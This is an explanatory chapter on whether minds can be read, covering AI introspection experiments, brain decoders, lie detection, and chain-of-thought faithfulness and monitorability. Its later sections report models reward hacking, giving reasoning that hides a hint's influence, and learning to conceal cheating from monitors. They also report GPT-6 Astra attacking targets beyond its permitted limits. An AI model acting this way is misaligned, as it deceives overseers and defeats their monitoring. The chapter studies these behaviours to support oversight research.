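Noticing an injected concept is more like noticing a tune in one's head than knowing what one has decided. Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to testing knowledge of intention. The researchers showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but they wrote the model's answer themselves, an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident.

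They then repeated the test, but injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the answer. The model often said it had meant to say "bread" and made up an explanation for why. Injecting the concept after the answer didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to have relied at least in part on its earlier activations, and not just on whether "bread" was a sensible reply.

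Like the people with the swapped photographs, the model explained a choice it hadn't made. But most of those people accepted the wrong photograph without anyone altering their memory of the choice, whereas the model usually denied intending the word until the researchers changed its activations. The experiment gives some reason to believe a model when it denies intending something, but it also shows that a model can explain its intentions in detail and still be wrong about them.

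### Have other researchers found the same?

Several groups have reproduced the basic result in models whose weights are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models, scoring whether a model detected an injected thought separately from whether it named the right concept. It concludes that detection doesn't depend on the content of the thought. A model may be able to tell that something odd has happened without being able to tell what.

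Some of Anthropic's results fit this. When the researchers injected random lists of numbers, Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a thought and named words such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern. A model that can detect only that something is unusual might still give a specific answer when asked for its reasons, and that answer could be a guess.

The detection itself may also have a simpler explanation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Lederman and Mahowald investigated whether a model detects an injection because the injection makes the text it is reading surprising. A model with the concept of bread injected into its activations might assign an unusually low probability to a conversation about interpretability research. It would then be detecting a mismatch between the text and its own predictions, which would be useful but much more limited than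 observing its own thoughts.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers prompt the model. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept early in a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model could detect it only from stored activations. By default, the injection had a negligible effect on the answers. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access such traces, the model detected 39.9 per cent of injections, with a false alarm rate of only 0.8 per cent. With a poetic document instead, the model was less likely to say yes after an injection than without one. So a model that reports nothing may still hold the information, and a different prompt might have brought it out.

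### Checking a reading against a report

A researcher who has built a tool for reading a model's intentions could try to check its readings by asking the model, as one might test a brain scanner by asking people what they were thinking. If the tool indicates that the model plans to deceive someone and the model denies it, either could be wrong, even if the model isn't lying. Agreement between them is better evidence, but only if they are likely to make different mistakes. The readers of the job applicant's file agreed almost perfectly with people who had never seen it, and on most questions both groups were wrong.

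A person's report still deserves considerable weight when she has recently made a decision, remembers it and has no motive to lie. It deserves less when she is explaining what caused the decision, and a model's report about its own workings deserves even less. A later chapter covers whether the reasoning a model writes out while it works is more trustworthy.

Nisbett and Wilson could tell that the shoppers were mistaken because the stockings they had laid out were identical, and Anthropic's researchers could score a model's answers because they knew what they had injected. To test a method for reading minds, researchers likewise need cases in which they have arranged or independently established what the person or model is thinking.

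## What can be read from a human brain?

Researchers who try to read thoughts from brain activity usually know the right answer in advance, because they have told a volunteer what to look at, type or think about. In recent experiments at Meta, volunteers typed sentences while a scanner measured the magnetic fields around their heads. Meta's software reconstructed memorised sentences with 29 per cent of the characters wrong on average, according to Dolan's *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (2026). A related system, Brain2Qwerty v2, got 39 per cent of words wrong, or 22 per cent for the best of nine volunteers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

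The useful signal in Brain2Qwerty v2 came mainly from the motor cortex, which controls the fingers. The software was therefore mostly detecting movements, and a camera above the keyboard would have identified the keystrokes more accurately. Learning on Wednesday what Ruth intended to say on Thursday would require decoding a plan that she wasn't yet physically carrying out.

### How a brain decoder works

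A decoder is software that estimates from brain activity what a person is perceiving, doing or thinking. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after nerve cells become more active, so it locates activity fairly precisely but blurs its timing. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head. Both capture timing well but locate activity poorly. Implanted electrodes capture both timing and location well, but only in the small patches of brain they reach, and they require surgery.

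In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) built a decoder that describes what people are watching. He scanned six people with fMRI while they watched video clips, and collected 20 written captions for each clip. A language model turned the captions into lists of numbers representing their meaning. Horikawa then used linear regression to predict those numbers from brain activity. If *x* is the list of activity levels across the brain and *y* is the list for the captions, the regression finds weights *W* that bring *Wx* close to *y* for the training clips. A penalty on large weights makes the regression less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

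He tested the decoder on clips it had not been fitted to. The decoder estimated the meaning numbers from the new brain activity, and a second language model kept replacing and adding words until it had a sentence whose numbers matched the estimate. He then checked whether the sentence was closer to the captions of the right clip than to those of 99 others. It was about half the time, compared with 1 time in 100 by guessing.

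A decoder must be tested on new data because a flexible one can memorise the recordings it was fitted to. Suva, Sajin and colleagues (2026), in *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture*, list published accuracies as high as 96 to 99 per cent for decoding silent speech from scalp recordings. They attribute these results to overfitting or to information leaking from the test recordings into the training. When they ran ten kinds of decoder under the same strict procedure, all ten scored within a narrow range not far above chance.

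Even on a proper test, a decoder can score well by using something other than brain activity. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, used data from 723 people who were reading or listening to sentences. Their method takes a three-second recording from the start of each word and identifies all the words in a sentence together. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, noticed that these recordings overlap by an amount that reveals how long each word lasted. They replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals that overlapped in the same way, and the method still identified 22.0 per cent of words, compared with 22.3 per cent from real recordings. When they removed the clue by decoding each real recording separately, 9.5 per cent of words were identified.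 The test used 50 common words, so chance was 2 per cent.

Language models can also make a poor reading look convincing. When the brain signal is unclear, Brain2Qwerty v2 may produce a fluent sentence that is entirely wrong. In one case it decoded a sentence about cars as "had she not fallen down the stairs". *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (Maghsoudi, Kankanala et al., 2026) found that decoding works best when the language model is given more weight for imagined speech than for heard speech. Text decoded from a thought therefore probably depends more on the language model, and less on the person, than text decoded from a sound.

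### Why an active region doesn't name a thought

Many popular claims about brain scans rely on reverse inference rather than a decoder. Someone sees that a region is active, knows that earlier studies linked it to an emotion or ability, and concludes that the person was feeling that emotion or using that ability. The psychologist Russell Poldrack examined reverse inference in a 2006 article. He searched a database of published experiments for activity in part of Broca's area, which is famous for its role in language. That part was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language, and in 199 of 2,353 that didn't.

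So activity there was about 2.3 times as likely during a language task as during other tasks. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that a person is using language should be only 69 per cent confident after seeing the region active. The inference is weaker still for regions that respond during many different tasks. In 2011, a marketing consultant wrote in the *New York Times* that people literally love their iPhones, citing as evidence that the sound of one ringing activated the insula. Poldrack and many colleagues replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies.

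A decoder improves on this because it uses the pattern of activity across many points and has a measured error rate. But that error rate applies only to the alternatives in the test. A decoder trained to distinguish adding from subtracting will output one or the other even if the volunteer is doing neither.

### Words and scenes

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues decoded continuous language from fMRI recordings. Three people listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and the researchers fitted a model that predicted their brain activity from the words. For a new story, a language model generated candidate wordings, and the decoder kept those whose predicted activity best matched the recording. The decoder usually recovered the gist rather than the exact words. For example, when the speaker said she didn't have her driver's license yet, it produced a sentence about a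 woman who hadn't started learning to drive. Its output was significantly closer to the story than expected by chance at 72 to 82 per cent of time points. It also recovered some of the meaning of stories that people told silently to themselves.

The method needed the person's cooperation. Decoders fitted to other people's brains performed barely above chance, and volunteers could spoil the decoding by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. The first of these limits has since weakened. In 2025, Tang and Huth adapted a decoder to new people using about an hour of recordings, some of them made while the people watched silent films. Those people still had to lie motionless in a scanner and pay attention.

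Horikawa's decoder also worked on memories. He fitted it to his six volunteers' brain activity as they watched clips, then applied it to their activity as they recalled clips. For the best participants, it identified the recalled clip from among 100 nearly 40 per cent of the time. It still worked when he left out the brain's language areas, so it wasn't just picking up words people were saying to themselves. But he told the volunteers which clips to recall, and his main results averaged five attempts at recalling each clip. He describes the output as an interpretation shaped by the captions and language models, not a literal reconstruction.

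The most direct recordings of silent speech come from Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. They studied four people with implanted electrodes who had lost intelligible speech through motor neurone disease (ALS) or a stroke. Three of them silently spoke sentences the researchers gave them, and a decoder tried to identify the words from their brain activity. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong, depending on the person. With 125,000 words, which the researchers tried with two people, it got 26 to 54 per cent wrong.

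Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they hadn't told participants to produce. One participant had to remember three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. A decoder using signals from an area involved in speech could identify which arrows she was remembering, apparently because she was repeating their names to herself. It failed when she had to remember the same kinds of movement as a drawing. When two other participants counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. But when the researchers asked people to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the decoded sentences were mostly gibberish. The researchers didn't publish them because they couldn't tell whether the sentences matched what the people were thinking.

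Other studies of silent speech have used much shorter lists of possible answers. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* (2024) reports very different results for two participants with electrodes in a different area. In *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference*, Guo, Jing and colleagues (2026) used a newer kind of MEG sensor to decode which category of text people were imagining.

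| Source | Recording | What the decoder had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* | Implanted electrodes | One of eight words | 79% and 23% for two people | 12.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | MEG | One of three categories | 48% | 33% |
| Suva and colleagues | EEG | One of four commands | 39% | 25% |
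| Suva and colleagues | EEG | One of eight words | 21% and 26% in two datasets | 12.5% |

### Decisions and intentions

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the best-known experiment on the timing of decisions. Participants flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a dot move quickly around a clock face, then reported where the dot was when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a movement. On average, this build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but by participants' reports, they became aware of wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of the decision.

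Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different explanation in 2012. They suggested that activity in the motor system drifts up and down at random, and that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, they move when it happens to cross a threshold. In their model, a running total *x* changes in each short time step Δ*t* by

(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

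where *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, *k* makes the total leak away, and *ξ* is random noise of strength *c*. Researchers calculate the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. If movements happen when noise carries the total over the threshold, the averaged recordings will show a rise, even though no decision began when the rise did. Share prices likewise tend to look as if they were climbing if one examines only the days before they reached a record high.

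Random drift may not fully explain the brain activity that precedes a freely chosen action. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a long wait with people told when to skip. Brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before the freely chosen skips. The random model could reproduce this only if the noise also fell before those skips, which suggests some systematic preparation. *The performance of mind* (2026) objects to the usual reading of Libet on different grounds, arguing that the participants had already formed a conscious intention to move when they took part and had left open only the exact moment. Libet's experiment therefore provides little evidence about the kind of intention that Bratman describes, which settles in advance what a person will do.

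Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) asked fourteen people to press a left or right button whenever they liked and to report when they had decided. A decoder used fMRI activity at the front of the brain to predict their choices with about 60 per cent accuracy, up to ten seconds before they said they had decided. Chance was 50 per cent. A follow-up with a stronger scanner, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), reached 57 per cent at best.

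A person can lean towards the left button without having decided to press it, so an early prediction that is right six times in ten needn't mean the person has decided. The brain activity may also reflect earlier choices rather than the coming one. People trying to be spontaneous tend to follow patterns, such as switching sides too often, and in 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska predicted choices from previous button presses alone about as well as from brain activity. Predictions are much more accurate just before a movement. In *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales* (2014), Salvaris and Haggard used EEG to predict with more than 83 per cent accuracy which hand people were about to move, but less than a second ahead.

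An experiment by John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues (2007) comes closest to reading Ruth's mind on Wednesday. Eight people secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers they hadn't yet seen. After a delay of several seconds, the numbers appeared, followed by a choice of answers that included both the sum and the difference, so each person's answer showed which calculation they had done. A decoder identified the intention from brain activity during the delay with up to 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People weren't yet calculating or preparing a particular movement, so this is evidence that a decoder can identify an intention before the person carries it out.

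Even so, the decoder only had to distinguish between two options, and the researchers had fitted it to the same person doing the same task. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* (2023) reports that fMRI could identify intentions when people had different reasons for an action, but not when the decoder was fitted in one context and tested in another. The evidence against any shared pattern was weak to moderate, so better methods might find one. For now, a decoder fitted while Ruth chose between sums could not be used to find out what she planned to tell her colleagues.

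### Can a machine detect a lie?

Lying requires an intention to deceive, so lie detection is the closest thing to an established practice of reading intentions. The polygraph measures breathing, blood pressure, pulse and sweating. In the usual test, the examiner compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other uncomfortable questions, such as whether the person has ever betrayed a friend. Guilty people should react more strongly to the questions about the crime. But an innocent person who is terrified of being convicted may also react this way, and a guilty person may stay calm.

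In 2003, the US National Research Council reviewed 57 studies of the polygraph. The median accuracy score in the laboratory studies was 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller 86 per cent of the time. The council thought accuracy was probably lower in real cases. Even with a test this accurate, most of the people flagged as liars can be innocent if few of those tested are guilty, as a later chapter explains.

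Brain-scan lie tests look for activity that accompanies lying, such as the extra effort of holding back a true answer. In a 2005 study by Andrew Kozel and colleagues, people pretended to steal a ring or a watch, and fMRI correctly identified which they had taken in 90 per cent of 31 cases, where guessing would have been right half the time. In a later study of a mock sabotage, Kozel's team identified all nine people who had taken part but wrongly identified 10 of the 15 who hadn't. People can also learn to beat such tests. In a 2011 study by Giorgio Ganis and colleagues, the test detected every liar until they learned to make tiny finger or toe movements at certain moments, after which it detected only a third.

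Another kind of test checks whether someone knows particular details. About 300 milliseconds after a person sees a rare item that means something to them, EEG shows a wave called the P300. John Meixner and Peter Rosenfeld (2011) had 12 students plan a mock terrorist attack, then showed them and 12 other students lists of cities, dates and methods. When the examiners knew the details of the plan, they identified all 12 planners and accused none of the others. But the wave shows only that a detail is meaningful to someone, so a detective investigating the plot would presumably react to the same city.

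Courts have mostly rejected these tests. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court in Washington, D.C. excluded evidence from a forerunner of the polygraph because scientists didn't generally accept the test. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, noting that scientists disagreed about its reliability. New Mexico, however, allows such evidence under certain conditions. In England and Wales, probation officers can make some offenders take polygraph tests, but prosecutors can't use the results against them in a criminal trial.

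The leading case on brain scans is *United States v. Semrau*. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of defrauding health insurers, offered fMRI evidence that he had believed his bills were correct. His intention was the main question in the case. The trial court excluded the evidence, and in 2012 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. Nobody knew the test's error rate outside the laboratory, and the testing company's expert admitted that he couldn't say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully. In 2008, a court in India had convicted a woman of murder partly on the basis of an EEG test. Two years later, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* that the authorities may not give anyone a polygraph or brain test against their will.

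### The law on brain data

International law forbids compelling people to reveal their thoughts, but it doesn't specify how this applies to brain recordings. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that calls for protecting mental privacy. Chile had gone further in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete recordings that a former senator had made with one of its headsets.

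The United States has no federal law specifically about neural data. Colorado and California began to treat it as sensitive personal information in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so it may not apply to a company that only wants to know what its customers are feeling. California's law excludes information inferred from sources other than the nervous system, such as a person's typing.

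These state laws mainly regulate companies, not the police. American police can compel a suspect to give a blood sample, because the constitutional protection against self-incrimination covers only testimony. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court suggested that a lie detector test might count as testimony even though it measures the body. The Court has never decided whether a brain scan would count. Some of the best protection comes from engineering. Kunz and colleagues built a decoder that stays off until the user silently says a password, which it recognised correctly in 98.75 per cent of trials.

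### Why attitudes are harder to read than content

Horikawa could fit a decoder on people watching scenes and then apply it to people remembering them, because the brain represents a scene in similar ways in both cases. For the same reason, the decoded description doesn't show whether the person is seeing the scene or remembering it. Kunz and colleagues found a similar overlap between words that people heard, read, said silently or tried to say aloud. Anyone who decoded Ruth's silent words on Wednesday would therefore still have to interpret them, as Carruthers thinks Ruth does herself.

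Some differences of this kind can be decoded. Kunz and colleagues found a separate signal that distinguished trying to speak from only imagining it, even in a man who could move nothing but his eyes. Guo and colleagues could distinguish people recalling their past from people imagining their future. In both studies, researchers could instruct participants to do one or the other and record many examples.

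Nobody can do the same with thoughts that arise unprompted. Jain (2026) argues in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* that researchers can't collect brain recordings paired with people's spontaneous inner monologue, and that even when they tell people what to say silently, they can't check that people comply. To build a scanner like the one in Kavka's toxin puzzle by the usual method, researchers would also need many recordings of people with serious intentions. Volunteers can choose to add or subtract on request because nothing depends on the choice, but the puzzle suggests that people can't form a serious intention just because an experimenter asks.

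## Does a language model's written reasoning show why it acts?

Many language models write a chain of thought, something like an inner monologue, before they answer. Anyone with access to this text can read it without a scanner or a decoder, whereas nobody can transcribe a person's spontaneous inner monologue. Whether the text shows why the model acts as it does depends on how it relates to the computation that produces the answer.

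### Is it thought, speech or action?

A model's chain of thought is output, like an answer or a command that deletes a file, but it is also part of how the model works out a problem. For example, once a model has written that 24 per cent of 30 per cent is 7.2 per cent, it can use that figure in later steps without calculating it again.

A chain of thought that later steps rely on is overt thinking, by the standard Levy applied to sums done on paper. It is less like ordinary speech, because it usually isn't addressed to anyone and users often see only a summary of it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary may leave out hesitations and changes of mind, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Whether writing a chain of thought counts as an action in Davidson's sense depends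 on whether language models do anything intentionally, which philosophers still dispute.

Much of a model's written reasoning doesn't express a decision. A model may write that it could pass a test by copying in the expected outputs, and then solve the problem properly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model checked the work of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by reading its reasoning. This monitor wrongly marked some runs as suspicious, partly because Sol had tried shortcuts and then removed them. Similarly, a colleague who found Ruth's plan might accuse her of a lie she never told.

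### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how closely a model's stated reasoning matches the process that produced its answer. Monitorability is how well a reader, human or machine, can use that reasoning to detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating.

Suppose a student asks a history question and mentions that a professor favours option C, which is wrong. The model picks C and writes, "The professor is right, because the speech is about trade routes." If it chose C only because of the professor, it has given a false reason for its choice, so its reasoning is unfaithful. But a monitor looking for answers swayed by authority would still flag it correctly. Suppose instead that a model accurately writes out the steps by which it concluded that a program has a security flaw, but the monitor knows too little about programming to see that one step is wrong.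 This reasoning is faithful, but it doesn't help the monitor detect the mistake.

Li and colleagues ran an experiment of each kind. In the first, the model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code, and the researchers found a pattern in its activations that went with identifying a flaw. Removing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote was connected to how it reached its verdict. In the second, a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but it agreed with the human grade only 42 per cent of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have matched the human grade 53 per cent of the time.

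In the second experiment, the researchers told the model that an expert favoured a wrong answer. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 selected cases into those where the model had adopted the expert's answer and those where it hadn't. But it would have done just as well with only the final answers. The researchers also failed, in seven attempts, to find a specific place in the network where the expert's opinion took effect. So the monitor's perfect score doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful, or even that reading it helped.

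### Does the text mention a hint?

The most common test of faithfulness resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, because the experimenter knows about an influence that the subject may not report. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model answers correctly without the hint but gives the hinted answer with it, the hint probably changed its answer. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

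Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test famous in 2023. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models tended to pick (A) on the next question too, and justified it with reasoning that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that had learned to reason at length before answering. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen's team found faithfulness rates as low as 25 per cent.

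Young tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. These models write their reasoning separately from the answer the user sees, so he could compare the two. He examined 10,506 cases in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
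| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed most of the signs of influence. For one model, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 94.7 per cent of cases, compared with 19.6 per cent for another. The kind of hint also mattered. In most answers that followed a professor's opinion, the models mentioned it openly, but they rarely told the user that they had relied on leaked information.

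These figures are less precise than they look. Young counted a hint as acknowledged if the text contained a word such as "professor", "source" or "pattern", which a model might use without admitting that the hint affected it. He also counted every hinted wrong answer as influenced, though a model might have made the same mistake without the hint. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model gave the expert's wrong answer 112 times, but it had answered correctly without the hint in only 48 of those cases. Young reports elsewhere that changing how responses are classified can shift a measured faithfulness rate by up to 30 percentage points. This may partly explain why his models mentioned hints in their reasoning so much more often than Chen's did.

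The test also covers only influences that researchers thought to insert. Even if a model's written reasoning always mentions a professor's opinion when the model follows it, the reasoning may never mention a bias that nobody has tested for.

### Does changing the text change the answer?

A second kind of test checks whether the model uses its reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for its answer. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as it does after the full reasoning, the rest probably made no difference. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of science questions, and more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems.

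The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. When they changed the 24 to 20 in its working for the problem about 24 per cent of 30 per cent, the model calculated 6 per cent and chose a wrong option. The results for each subject were similar to those from cutting the text. The model relied on its reasoning most for the algebra problems, where writing out the steps raised its accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent. On the easiest science questions, it scored 96 per cent with or without the steps.

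Two other experiments tested whether the reasoning helped for some reason other than its meaning. When the researchers replaced it with rows of dots, the model did no better than without any reasoning, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit. When they paraphrased it, the model did about as well, so it probably wasn't relying on information hidden in the exact wording. These results come from a 2023 model that typically wrote about four sentences of reasoning, while newer models can write thousands of words.

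*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar test that corrupts steps at different points and cuts everything after them. Young reports that researchers have found that steps matter less once a model is 70 to 85 per cent of the way through its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the closing paragraphs might therefore be reading the part that least affected the answer.

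Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at every step. For each one, they identify the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then measure how much the model's choice of that step depends on this set and how much it depends on other earlier steps. The unfaithful share is

*D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

where *D*₂ is the information that steps draw from their logical support, and *D*₁ is the extra information they draw from the rest of the reasoning. Suppose a model works out a train's journey time from its speed and distance. If deleting an earlier remark about the weather makes the model much less likely to reach the same time, that adds to *D*₁.

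Liu and colleagues found that unfaithfulness in reaching an answer was associated with greater uncertainty about that answer, but had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether it was correct. So a correct answer is poor evidence that the reasoning was faithful. Their measure compares the reasoning steps only with each other, so it could miss the influence of a hint in the question that led the model directly to its answer.

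None of these tests can by itself prove that a chain of thought shows why a model acted. If cutting the text changes the answer, the model was using the text, but a hint may have influenced what it wrote. The reasoning may also be accurate even when cutting it changes nothing, just as a person who already knows that 7 times 8 is 56 can still work it out correctly on paper.

### When does the reasoning have to be in the text?

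The best argument for reading a chain of thought is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. A single pass through the model's layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so for a longer problem the model has to write down intermediate results. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that in such cases the reasoning is part of the computation and not just a rationalisation of it. A model that can carry out a complicated piece of sabotage only by planning it in writing is likely to leave evidence that a monitor can find.

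Lanham and colleagues' results fit this argument, since their model relied most on its reasoning for the problems it found hardest. There is also some practical support from a security test in July 2026, during which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

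But a model can need its written reasoning without revealing what a monitor wants to know. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a version of this. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output and *Y* the property of interest, such as whether the output cheats. Suppose *Y* depends only on the output and the prompt. Then the information that the reasoning gives about the output has two parts:

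*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

The first part concerns whether the model cheats, and the second concerns everything else about the output. If the model needs its reasoning, the total is above zero, but the first part could still be zero. For example, the reasoning might determine how a program sorts a list but not whether it cheats on the tests. In that case, even a perfect monitor would detect cheating no better with the reasoning than with the prompt alone.

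The argument also applies better to how a model does something than to why. If Ruth had to work out a false timeline on paper, anyone who found her notes could see that she was preparing to mislead the meeting, but the notes might not mention that she was afraid of her manager. Likewise, a model may have to write out a plan to cheat, but its inclination to cheat may come from training and require no written reasoning.

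In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the limits it had been given. In the runs the institute examined for this behaviour, the model always considered what was within the limits in its written reasoning, so it hadn't simply overlooked the question. But it also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't yet tell how far this affected the model's actions. Investigators had a similar difficulty with Valle, whose messages described crimes in detail without showing whether he meant to commit them.

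Fazl Barez and colleagues responded to broader claims about written reasoning in a 2025 report, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, arguing that reasoning can be coherent and plausible without showing what produced the answer. According to Li and colleagues, about a quarter of the papers Barez's team surveyed treated a model's written reasoning as evidence that people could interpret the model. The share was higher in fields such as medicine.

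Barez and Emmons can both be right, because explaining a decision requires more complete reasoning than catching sabotage does. A doctor who reads a model's reasons for a diagnosis wants to know whether they include everything that mattered. They might not, since the model may have been able to make the diagnosis without writing anything. A monitor looking for sabotage only needs the model to write down enough to reveal it.

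### Why does rewarding innocent-looking reasoning backfire?

If a company finds its model planning to cheat and penalises such plans during training, the model's reasoning would look better but could become useless as evidence.

Suppose a model earns one point whenever its program passes some tests. An honest attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and cheating always works. A grader then starts to deduct a point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating:

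| What the model does | Average points before the penalty | Average points after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats, and its reasoning mentions it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats, and its reasoning looks innocent | 1 | 1 |

The more points a behaviour earns in training, the more common it becomes. The penalty for open cheating makes it less rewarding than honesty, but cheating with innocent-looking reasoning now earns the most. This can happen even if the model has no wish to deceive.

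The monitor's findings lose their value as a result. Suppose the model cheats in 20 per cent of runs, and its reasoning reveals this in nine out of ten of them. If a monitor finds nothing suspicious in a run, the chance that the model cheated falls from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. If training removes every mention of cheating but leaves the cheating itself unchanged, the chance stays at 20 per cent, because the reasoning looks innocent whether or not the model cheated.

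Anwar and colleagues produced this result with a small model and difficult maths problems. They made the scoring accept any negative number as well as the correct answer, and also rewarded the model when a monitor found its reasoning acceptable. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while exploiting the flaw in the scoring. When they added a reward for reasoning that carried more information about the model's output, it cheated less and its reasoning became more open. This is encouraging, but the problems were artificial and the model was far smaller than current commercial models.

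The simplest precaution is to hide the reasoning from the graders that award points during training. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it argued that monitoring would work only if the company didn't train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that its training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning.

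A model's reasoning can become less informative even when it is hidden from graders. Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning can come to conceal cheating even when nothing in training penalises its content. Rewarding only the final answer also gives a model no reason to write down steps it doesn't need.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, and announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card calls the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability "substantial".

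OpenAI measured this by giving Astra various tasks and asking a monitor questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears. When the monitor read only the reasoning, it scored lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths.

Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was often short and sometimes empty, so it left out evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed, but not on every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning presented them as independent conclusions. But in some tests, its final answers disclosed such influences more often than its predecessor's did.

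Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave it competition maths problems and required an immediate answer. It estimated that Astra had a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a person about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems during training. The result still weakens the argument from necessity, since a monitor can count on seeing only the reasoning that a model has to write down. That argument still seems to hold for harder tasks, because OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required it to write.

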